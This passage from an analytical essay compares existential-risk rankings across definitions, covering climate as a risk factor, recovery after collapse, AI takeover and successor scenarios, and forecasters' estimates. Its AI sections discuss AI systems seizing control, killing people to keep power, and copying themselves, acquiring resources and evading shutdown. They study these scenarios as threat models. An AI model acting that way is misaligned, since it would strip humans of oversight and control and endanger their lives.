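The critics have a strong point about emissions, since current policies lead to much less warming than the highest scenarios. But this mainly lowers the chance of reaching 5°C or 6°C. Much of the argument in "Climate Endgame" is about what a smaller rise might do to fragile societies, and a study that assumes very high emissions does not answer that question.

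### Hazards that make other hazards worse

Climate change could act as a risk factor. Failed harvests might bring down governments or worsen disputes between nuclear-armed neighbours. States that felt threatened might take more risks with new weapons or AI, or try to cool the planet with poorly tested methods.

An invented example shows how much a ranking by direct cause can miss. Suppose severe climate disruption has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 0.01% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. It would raise the chance of a great-power war from 10% to 15%, and one such war in 50 ends in an existential catastrophe. It would also raise the risk posed by a dangerous new technology from 5% to 5.5%.

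| Source of risk | Ranking by direct cause | Risk removed by preventing severe climate disruption |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | 5.10% | 0.10 points |
| Great-power war | 0.22% | 0.02 points |
| Climate disruption | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| Total | 5.33% | 0.13 points |

Climate disruption ranks last as a direct cause, at 0.01%, but preventing it would reduce risk by 0.13 percentage points, 13 times as much. Most of that reduction appears in the technology row, where a reader looking for the effects of climate change would probably miss it.

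Ord makes a similar estimate for real hazards, suggesting that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, around 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone. A war between great powers could hasten dangerous work on AI or engineered pathogens even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

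Nobody has measured effects like these for climate change. There have been few great-power wars, and none took place in a world 3°C warmer than before industrialisation. Halstead's best guess was that the indirect routes add an existential risk of about 1 in 100,000, although he could imagine assumptions that brought it close to 1 in 1,000. Someone who expects strained governments to race for powerful AI could reasonably give a higher estimate, and that disagreement would be as much about AI and international politics as about the climate.

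### The problem of double counting

Indirect effects cannot simply go in the same column as direct ones, because they would be counted twice. In the example, the total risk is 5.33%. Replacing climate disruption's 0.01% with 0.13% and leaving the other rows alone would raise the apparent total to 5.45%, but the rows for technology and war already include the extra 0.12 points.

Subtracting them from those rows would correct the total, but it would understate the benefit of preventing war. If a failed harvest leads to a war that ends civilisation, either a better harvest or a successful peace negotiation could have prevented the disaster. Both should get full credit when deciding what to prevent, so the credits can add up to more than the total risk.

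It helps to keep two lists of risks. The first assigns each catastrophe to a single cause, so its entries add up to the total risk. The second shows how far the total would fall if a given hazard or risk factor disappeared, and its entries should never be added together. The second list is more useful for setting priorities, but its entries are harder to estimate. It could also grow indefinitely, because poverty, corruption and mistrust could all qualify as risk factors. Identifying something as a risk factor reveals very little about its importance without some estimate of its effect.

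### Where the two hazards stand

On an extinction-only definition, nuclear war ranks well below AI in the tournament, and climate change probably ranks lower still. Nuclear war moves to the top of the superforecasters' ranking when mass death is used as a proxy for the broad collapse-based definition. Climate change should rise too, but it was not among the tournament's five hazards, and nobody can say with much confidence where it would rank. On the narrow collapse-based definition, the position of both depends on whether survivors could rebuild. Climate change could affect their chances even after a collapse it did not cause, because they would have to rebuild in a hotter and less stable climate.

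Using his potential-based definition, Ord estimates that nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times higher, and his estimate for natural pandemics is ten times lower. Different evidence would change the estimates for nuclear war and climate change. Convincing evidence that city fires cannot lift much soot into the stratosphere would be a good reason to lower the estimate for nuclear war. The physical route from climate change to extinction already looks very unlikely, so a large revision to that estimate would have to come from learning how societies behave under several degrees of warming.

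## Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

A ranking on the narrow collapse-based definition needs a probability that the broad one can ignore, the chance that people never recover from a collapse:

narrow collapse risk = P(extinction) + P(collapse with survivors) × P(no recovery | collapse)

The narrow ranking is almost the same as the extinction-only one if recovery is almost certain. If recovery is doubtful, hazards that often cause collapse but rarely extinction, such as nuclear war, move up. The probability of recovery also affects potential-based rankings, which also count cases in which people rebuild a civilisation that, because of the collapse, later loses most of its potential.

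### Reasons to expect recovery

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people would probably rebuild. According to a summary of his chapter by the video maker A Happier World, a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have modern tools and machines to use or copy, and some would be engineers, chemists or farmers. Getting back to today's level might still take centuries.

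Much written knowledge would survive even a large nuclear war. According to the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, there are at least 230,000 libraries in the few countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. Survivors would also have crops that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed from wild plants. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that inventing it does not take rare luck once the climate is suitable.

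Regions have also recovered from heavy losses. Europe's population returned to its old level within about two centuries of the Black Death. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima, and ten years later the city had more residents than before the attack. Rome had about a million people at the height of the empire and did not pass that number again until the 1930s.

These cases are only weak evidence about a global collapse. The rest of Japan helped Hiroshima rebuild, but after a worldwide disaster there might be no undamaged region to help. MacAskill also concedes that the comparison with 2500 BC is imperfect. A society that has just lost 99% of its members may be in much worse condition than one that has always been small, just as he was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six but would die if his weight fell to that now.

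### What could prevent it

Industry is less certain to return after a collapse than farming, because industrialisation has started only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may have needed an unusual combination of conditions, or British methods may have spread so quickly that nobody else had time to invent them separately. MacAskill notes that the Americas were not close to industrial technology in 1500, despite thousands of years of farming. He still expects fewer obstacles the second time, because people would probably know that industry was possible and roughly how it worked.

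Historians disagree about how much industrialisation depended on luck. Beckstead (2015) reports conversations with several of them in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, a post on the GiveWell blog. David Christian thought that some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought that Europe's scientific culture was so unusual that, without it, nobody would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. If Mokyr is right, survivors would need to preserve that culture as well as written knowledge.

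Survivors would also have fewer natural resources. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes easily accessible fossil fuels as a one-time endowment that people have used up. Survivors could smelt metal with charcoal and generate electricity from rivers and wind, but according to A Happier World, 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal. Scrap metal would help at first, but Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, estimates that much of the metal ever refined would corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. Modern farming also washes nutrients such as phosphorus from the soil into the sea, where a poor society could not easily recover them.

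The climate might be worse as well. MacAskill's best guess is that warming from past emissions would stay roughly level for ten thousand years. He argues, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), that climate change would damage farming less in temperate regions than in the tropics, that thawing would open up new land, and that richer countries could adapt. The first two points would still hold after a collapse, but there might be no rich countries left to adapt.

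Small populations can lose skills, too. In his notes, MacAskill quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually stopped making bone tools and, by Henrich's account, eating fish. When only a few people practise a craft, nobody in the next generation may be as good at it as the best teacher was. Books would help survivors keep some skills, but much of what a surgeon or toolmaker knows is hard to learn by reading.

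Even if civilisation would probably recover from one collapse, it may not recover from a long series of them. If each collapse has an independent 90% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering from five in a row is 59%. Slow recovery is also dangerous, because a population without modern technology would remain exposed to natural disasters. At Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk, 0.1% per century, the risk over 10,000 years would be nearly 10%.

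The policy researcher Haydn Belfield examines these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment summarising the chapter, Belfield wrote that unrecovered collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. Beckstead guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not". Neither estimate is precise enough to put into the formula, but the formula can still give the probability of permanent collapse above which the ranking would change.

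### A break-even calculation

The superforecasters' medians for 2100, which Hadshar reports, were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe, 0.074% for extinction by nuclear weapons and 0.38% for extinction by AI. Let x be the share of non-extinction nuclear catastrophes that become unrecovered collapses. The nuclear risk on the narrow definition then equals AI's extinction risk when

0.074% + x × (4% − 0.074%) = 0.38%

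which gives x ≈ 7.8%. In other words, about one in 13 of the nuclear catastrophes that left survivors would have to end in permanent collapse. Some of these wars would not bring down civilisation. If only half of them did, about 16% of the collapses would have to be permanent.

This leaves out collapses caused by AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe, including a 1.75% chance of causing one without extinction. If the same share, x, of these non-extinction catastrophes also became unrecovered collapses, nuclear weapons would not match AI until x reached about 14%. The table applies several values of x to every hazard.

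| Hazard | x = 0 | x = 1% | x = 8% | x = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.40% | 0.52% | 0.73% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.39% | 0.86% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.17% |

Natural pathogens rank above engineered ones once x exceeds about 4%. Using the specialists' medians, AI ranks above nuclear weapons at every value of x, because the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the nuclear experts for both extinction and catastrophes with survivors.

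This is only an illustration, because the medians come from different forecasters and there is no reason to expect x to be the same for every hazard. A nuclear war could destroy factories and cool the climate, while a pandemic would leave buildings, machines and farmland intact, so x is probably lower for pathogens. AI is harder to judge. In a comment on the GiveWell version of Beckstead's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI catastrophe is much more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilisation, since the machines could carry on without people. If so, few AI catastrophes might be collapses in the usual sense.

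### Beckstead on disasters short of extinction

Beckstead wrote his post for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds work on global catastrophic risks. He was replying to people who care mainly about the very long-term future and therefore want to focus almost entirely on preventing extinction. They assume that humanity would eventually recover from any lesser catastrophe and that its prospects would be more or less unchanged.

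Beckstead accepts their moral priority but doubts this assumption. For nearly every hazard he considers, except perhaps AI, disasters that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely than extinction. So even if each such disaster had only a modest chance of causing permanent damage, the total risk from them could be "in the same rough ballpark" as the risk from extinction.

Given the tournament's extinction ratios, if about 2% of the nuclear catastrophes that left survivors caused permanent damage, the risk from that damage would match the extinction risk from nuclear weapons. For AI the share would have to be about 22%, which fits Beckstead's decision to treat AI separately.

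His case rests largely on the fact that nobody fully understands why science, wealth and political freedom have advanced unusually fast over the past few centuries. He compares humanity to someone with very little experience of trees who is looking after a sapling. If a storm tore off 40% of its branches, the sapling might survive, but its owner could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

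Past disasters give little reason for confidence that a collapsed civilisation would recover. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed about 5% of humanity or less, and the Black Death, which killed a much larger share, struck before rapid progress began. A reader pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped the surviving peasants by raising wages and weakening serfdom. Beckstead replied that a similar loss might affect a modern economy very differently. That is a fair reply, but it also means that past disasters are not evidence that such a loss would do lasting harm.

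### Recovery with worse values

Civilisation might regain all of its technology and still have a worse future. Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because these might be much worse for later progress than today's. Beckstead suggests several ways this could happen. A disaster that hit open societies hardest would shift power towards authoritarian ones. Survivors might become less tolerant, or return to frequent wars between states. If they then developed powerful AI under a violent or oppressive government, they might make mistakes that nobody could undo.

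Suppose a collapse has a 95% chance of being followed by recovery, and the recovered civilisation has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent disaster that would not have happened without the collapse. The chance of a permanent loss is then 5% + (95% × 10%), or 14.5%. The narrow collapse-based definition counts only the 5%, while a potential-based assessment counts all 14.5%, nearly two-thirds of which comes from cases where civilisation recovers first. Better seed banks or technical manuals might reduce the 5% without reducing the rest.

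A collapse, though appalling, could also improve the world's prospects. It might serve as a warning, or give people more time to become wiser before they developed the most dangerous technologies. Beckstead thinks the dangers outweigh these possible benefits. He says the 1918 flu made people take pandemics more seriously but did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons. He also sees no strong reason to expect that a collapse would slow technology more than social progress. He admits that this judgement would be hard to justify formally. Someone who thinks present institutions are badly prepared for advanced AI could reasonably be less worried about a delay.

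### Meeting dangerous technology a second time

A recovered civilisation would again have to survive the period between inventing weapons that could destroy it and becoming secure. Arepo argues that scarcer resources would make this period longer. In his simple model, a civilisation faces an annual risk r of collapse for N years, and its chance of getting through is

P(success) = (1 − r)ᴺ

Success here means settling other stars. The table uses his case in which the dangerous period lasts 155 years for the present civilisation, which has already survived 80 of them. The other columns show a second civilisation's chances of success if it has to start the period again and takes 1.4, 4 or 16 times as long to get through it.

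| Annual risk of collapse | Present civilisation | Second, 1.4 times as long | Second, 4 times as long | Second, 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 80% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 80% | 52% | 16% | Almost 0 |
| 1.6% | 30% | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the top row, a collapse from which recovery is certain cuts the chance of success from 93% to 54% if the second period is four times as long. If we ignore any third attempt, that is a loss of about 42%, below both of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe (50% and 90%). If the second period is 16 times as long, the loss is about 91%, which exceeds both thresholds even though civilisation recovers.

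Arepo offers these numbers as guesses and says it is hard to estimate the slowdown even to within a factor of ten. Critics have suggested that leftover materials would make a second attempt as easy as the first. Arepo answers that these materials would help only once, and that much of them would be gone if recovery took more than a few centuries. He also accepts that his argument becomes irrelevant if human-level AI arrives soon and either kills everyone or solves humanity's other problems. The model is also limited because it measures success by settlement of other stars, which leaves out the value of a long, happy history on Earth.

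### Would life without industry be a catastrophe?

Some people would not regard a permanent loss of industry as a catastrophe. Their objection is close to Cremer and Kemp's doubts about potential-based definitions. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that ordinary people often ended up better off when unequal and exploitative states fell in the past. He expects a global collapse today to be much worse, because people now depend on complex systems and have far more destructive weapons.

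The objection does not affect an extinction-only ranking, which ignores how survivors live. Both collapse-based definitions still count the collapse, because they depend on what happens to civilisation, but the objection challenges the reason for ranking hazards that way. It matters most to potential-based definitions. Suppose one billion people live without industry for as long as eight billion would otherwise have lived with it, and their lives are equally good. The loss in total years of life is 87.5%, which meets a loss threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. If humanity would otherwise have settled other stars, the loss is close to 100%. For someone who cares mainly about whether people live freely and fairly, there might be no loss. Such a person could leave most unrecovered collapses out of the potential-based ranking. The risk assigned to nuclear war in that ranking would then exceed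 its extinction risk mainly because of what a recovered civilisation might become.

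## AI takeover and replacement by AI successors

The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would still control whatever was left. After an AI takeover, people might be healthy, numerous and well fed, but never again decide anything important. Or they might be extinct, replaced by AI successors whose lives go well.

Whether AI ranks first depends on three questions. Do AI systems take control of the world? If they do, do humans die out? And does the resulting future have much value? The species version of an extinction-only definition needs answers about control and survival, while a potential-based definition needs answers about control and value. If t is the probability of a takeover, d the probability that humans then die out, and b the probability that the takeover costs most of the future's value, then

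extinction risk = t × d

potential-based risk = t × b

Suppose t, the chance of an AI takeover, is 20%, and d, the chance that a takeover causes human extinction, is 25%. The extinction risk is then 5%. If b, the chance that a takeover destroys long-term potential, is 80%, the potential-based risk is 16%. If b is only 10%, because the AI systems would probably build a good civilisation of their own, the potential-based risk is 2%. The potential-based risk is larger than the extinction risk when b exceeds d. New evidence about t changes both risks in proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The formulas leave out harm that AI could do without taking over, such as helping someone build a weapon.

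### Would AI systems kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill us all. According to a critical post, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, they think this is about as obvious as that a person would lose at chess to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. But an AI that took control would not necessarily kill everyone, so the claim that everyone dies needs a separate argument.

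One reason an AI might kill people, given in the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that they could fight back. They could also build another AI to compete with the first. Ryan Greenblatt adds in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover more likely to succeed. Weaker AI systems would have more reason to do this, because they would find it harder to win or keep power by gentler means. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

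AI systems with effectively all the power might also kill people as a side effect of expanding their industry until it boiled the oceans or destroyed the living things that people depend on. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the systems had some reason to prevent it. He sees a smaller danger that training leaves AI systems with particular goals about people, such as altering their minds without consent, which he counts as a kind of death.

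The main counterargument is that AI systems could spare people at almost no loss to themselves. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach in space by well under a billionth. Even slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined Earth.

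AI systems' concern for keeping humans alive might be left over from training, or it might come from the prospect of trade, if they expect to meet aliens who would reward them for it. Some researchers also take seriously "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. During a takeover, AI systems might also spare people to keep human allies.

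Greenblatt gives three reasons why AI systems that cared slightly about people might still save no one. The systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. Several systems might be competing, so that any that paused to protect people fell behind. Or they might never act on their concern, much as human organisations neglect minor, easy aims unrelated to their main work.

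A reader of the notes accepted this reasoning but thought AI systems had at most a 10–15% chance of caring about people even slightly. The reader argued that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover, and that a partly successful attempt might produce systems that preferred simulated people who praised their work all day. If the reader is right, and AI systems that don't care let everyone die, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at least 85%. Sparing people would take few resources, but that can't settle the disagreement because it matters only to a system that gives human lives some weight.

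### Estimates that separate takeover from death

Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated on a podcast in 2023 that AI had a 10–20% chance of taking control and leaving many or most people dead. The headline of Al-Sibai's report on the remark, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of the range. Christiano then published a separate guess for each outcome, partly because people had misunderstood his numbers. The table divides his figures into non-overlapping outcomes. The figures cover the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

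| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover in which most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Any of these | 46% |

These guesses put the risk at 20% if it means mass death, 22% if it means takeover and 46% if it means a ruined future. Outcomes in which most people are still alive make up 26 of those 46 percentage points. None of the rows gives the chance of extinction, because Christiano uses "most people" to mean more than half.

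He also divides the 22% for takeover. Systems that humans build account for 15 percentage points, and more capable systems built by those systems account for the other seven. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. Only the 15% relates closely to his own work, and he warns that his estimate for the same thing might be 33% one day and 66% the next.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research start from the assumption that a takeover has happened. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of extinction within 300 years is about 25%. The extinction figure comes from three rough estimates:

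| Cause of extinction | Probability, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power | 5% |
| A desire to kill or alter people | 4% |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much AI systems would care about people. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would care at least slightly, and about a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough, so people would be safe from industrial expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. He raises that figure somewhat because some systems might care a good deal, or might not want to expand quickly. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. With a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that 35% die, the expected death toll is about half of all people.

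Christiano's figures also imply that most people die in half of all takeovers. Greenblatt's estimate of mass death is fairly close, although his half is the average share of the population killed rather than a probability. The tournament's AI experts gave an extinction ratio of 25%, the same as Greenblatt's chance of extinction, but their ratio applies to AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, whether or not AI takes control.

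Greenblatt says that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% should make little difference to what people do, because humanity loses control of its future either way. This is reasonable for someone who counts lost potential and expects AI systems to do little of value with the world. For someone who counts only extinction, a takeover is nine times as dangerous at 90% as at 10%.

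*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives much lower odds of a takeover. It puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI is used in some other way to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%. On these figures, a ranking that counted only takeovers would leave out most of the risk from AI.

Such numbers are misleadingly precise. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, but a single number would hide how little we know about the die. There is similar uncertainty in the disagreement between Greenblatt and his reader about extinction after a takeover, so a range from 25% to 85% describes the state of knowledge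 better than its midpoint would.

### Successors and the value of their future

Greaves holds that replacement by AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and can feel, or if they create other beings with good lives. A successful takeover would be good evidence that the AI systems were intelligent, but almost no evidence about whether they could feel.

Some people welcome succession. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. The economist Robin Hanson sees AI systems as a kind of descendant. He points out that our biological descendants would also develop values we might dislike, so he thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change.

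The usual reply is that a system can be highly intelligent and still have worthless goals. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that a future missing one of them might be worth very little. Beings who valued pleasure but never felt boredom, for example, might repeat a single pleasant experience forever. If he is right, only a small share of possible goals would lead to a good future, and successors would need more than a vague resemblance to us to bring one about.

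Not everyone finds the paperclip example convincing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reproduces a discussion in which one forecaster doubted that a mind with a deep understanding of the universe would use it to hoard resources for some narrow purpose. The forecaster suggested that it might prefer to explore, create beauty or do something beyond human understanding. The moderator replied that all of these would also take resources. That helps explain why such an AI might endanger people, but it leaves open whether its use of the resources would be valuable.

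Hanson's comparison is strongest against the assumption that humans would otherwise keep their present values. But human children inherit bodies, feelings and much of their upbringing from their parents, while AI systems may inherit little beyond text and training goals. Nobody knows how much of what people value would survive in AI successors, so b could reasonably be anywhere from low to very high.

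Two invented cases show how the ranking of risks can reverse from one definition to another. In both, the expected value of the future is 100 if no catastrophe occurs and 0 if humanity and all possible successors disappear.

In the first case, humans gradually have fewer children while AI systems take over their work, and the last people die peacefully of old age. The AI successors flourish and achieve 80% of the value that people could have expected. This is a catastrophe under the species version of an extinction-only definition, but not under a potential-based definition that uses Greaves's thresholds of 50% or 90%, because only 20% of the value is lost.

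In the second case, AI systems take control, keep eight billion people comfortable on Earth, and use the rest of the reachable universe for something worthless. Nobody dies, so extinction-only definitions don't count the takeover. If life on Earth accounted for only 1% of the future's expected value, the takeover destroys the other 99%, which makes it a catastrophe at both of Greaves's thresholds.

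| After a takeover | Extinction-only (species) | Extinction-only (successor) | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, successors flourish | Yes | No | No |
| Humans die out, only unfeeling machines remain and create nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans survive, AI systems create a good future | No | No | No |
| Humans survive, AI systems waste most of the future | No | No | Yes |

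Whether keeping people as comfortable captives counts as a catastrophe depends on what they would otherwise have done. Someone who cares only about well-being and never expected humanity to leave Earth would see little loss. Someone who thinks the future is worth much only if people direct it themselves might call both takeovers that leave survivors catastrophes, however good the AI systems' civilisation turned out to be.

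### What the sceptics and the concerned disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its tournament is useful here because the same people forecast several outcomes over several periods. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

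The two groups' estimates of "existential catastrophe" by 2100 use a narrower definition than Ord's. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, an event counted only if it caused extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning one that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is close to the narrow collapse-based one. A takeover that left billions of people in a rich but powerless society would not count.

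The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome and period | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecovered collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any outcome in the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the wider set in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

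Counting a wider range of outcomes removed most of the proportional gap between the groups, even before the institute extended the period. The groups nearly agreed on whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. They differed most on whether AI would deliberately cause extinction, which the concerned group gave a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%.

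Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone in so short a time, especially without much better robots. One added that a misaligned AI would have no reason to keep to human deadlines. If it were effectively immortal, it could sterilise people slowly instead of killing them, and extinction might come long after 2100. The concerned participants started from the precedent of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

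The groups also disagreed about when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Of all the questions, this was the closest to a forecast of when AI will take control. Some participants distinguished control from value, saying they would not necessarily regard this outcome as bad.

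The near-agreement over 1,000 years concerns the wider set of outcomes, which does not match a potential-based definition. That set includes a temporary halving of the population, from which humanity might fully recover, but leaves out a permanent loss of control in which people are satisfied. The sceptics' medians for the time before 2100, the following century and the rest of the millennium add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because different people can supply the median for each answer. The institute chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, so they do not represent any wider group.

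In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, neither side persuaded the other. One reader suggested that the concerned side had the harder case to make, because it was predicting a break with history and could not simply point to past events. Another replied that this didn't make its conclusion any more likely. The second reader thought that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument is not good enough.

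### What evidence about AI control can show

Experts on loss of control disagree about what it includes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, describes a situation with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be permanent. Their own scheme classifies events by severity and persistence. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.

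The scheme excludes human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Disempowerment would also be hard to place, since a comfortable captivity could last forever while causing little of the economic damage the scheme uses to compare events. A government that used the strict category to define the worst case would prepare for extinction and might overlook a takeover that left everyone alive.

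Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any scenario, but they think society will very probably face a threat of losing control at some point. They expect companies and governments to give more capable systems wider permissions and more important work, because this will bring economic and strategic advantages. Even if developers learned to give AI the right goals, an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough access could cause a loss of control.

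The sceptics and the concerned found one test of this that both sides cared about. They asked whether, by the end of 2030, the AI evaluation organisation METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts. Two of the concerned participants would become less worried if the answer was yes. Concerned participants' reasons included that a clear demonstration might lead governments to act, and that a system willing to reveal such abilities might be safe.

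Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, compare what AI systems can do with what people can do to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, restrain and stop them. The gap G widens when capability grows faster than control. There is no common unit for measuring the two, and a wider gap would not prove that disaster was coming, because existing safeguards might still be more than adequate. They say research on present systems can establish that particular failures happen, such as a system pursuing a badly specified goal or behaving unpredictably in new conditions. It cannot by itself give a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

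Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether AI systems could take control. A model escaping its developers' restrictions would be a reason to raise t, which would move AI up every ranking that counts the results of a takeover. But it would reveal little about whether a more powerful system would spare the people it had defeated. Studies of whether models keep some concern for people while pursuing other goals would bear more directly on survival, though a model being tested lacks the power to determine whether people survive. Evidence on whether the future would have value is even scarcer, because it requires knowing which machines can feel and which ways of life are good.

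### Whether AI ranks first

The table shows where AI ranks in the forecasts of the tournament's two groups, using deaths of more than 10% of humanity as a proxy for the broad collapse-based definition.

| Definition | Superforecasters | Specialists in each hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only (species) | First | First |
| Extinction-only (successor) | First if more than about 19% of AI-caused extinctions leave no sentient successors | First if more than about 33% do |
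| Collapse-based (broad) | Second, behind nuclear weapons | First |
| Collapse-based (narrow) | First, unless about 14% or more of catastrophes with survivors end in permanent collapse | First |
| Potential-based | No forecast | No forecast |

The conditions for the successor version come from dividing the extinction risk of the second-ranked hazard by that of AI. For the superforecasters, the second-ranked hazard is nuclear weapons, at 0.074% compared with 0.38% for AI. For the specialists, it is engineered pathogens, at 1% compared with 3% for AI. The successor version could therefore move AI out of first place even if the chance that AI kills every human stayed the same.

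The sceptics and the concerned group gave forecasts only for AI, so their answers do not provide a full ranking. A rough comparison of the sceptics' 0.12% with the tournament superforecasters' nuclear estimates suggests that, on the narrow collapse-based definition, nuclear weapons would rank above AI if just 1.2% of nuclear catastrophes with survivors led to permanent collapse. With the concerned group's 20%, AI stays far ahead whatever the chance of recovery.

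On a potential-based definition, Ord ranks AI first, and Christiano's guesses support him unless succession is very likely to go well. With Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover and Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, takeover alone ranks above pandemics if it has more than about a 15% chance of destroying most of the future's value. Someone who shares Sutton's optimism might put that chance lower, but would still have to consider the damage AI could do without taking over, by helping a dictatorship last forever or by gradually reducing people's influence. Christiano gives a 15% chance of irreversible damage without takeover or mass death, which is more than four times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, although he does not attribute all of it to AI.

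## Permanent dictatorship and technological stagnation

A dictator who used AI to rule the world forever could leave billions of people alive, and so could an economy that permanently stopped advancing. Extinction-only definitions therefore give these outcomes no weight, and collapse-based definitions give them none as long as farms and factories keep running. Their rank under potential-based definitions depends on how long they would last and how much better the future would otherwise have been, and there is little evidence on either.

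### How past dictatorships ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature, from ordinary authoritarian ones. Authoritarian government has been durable throughout history, but the main totalitarian regimes were not. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments killed far fewer people after Stalin and Mao died.

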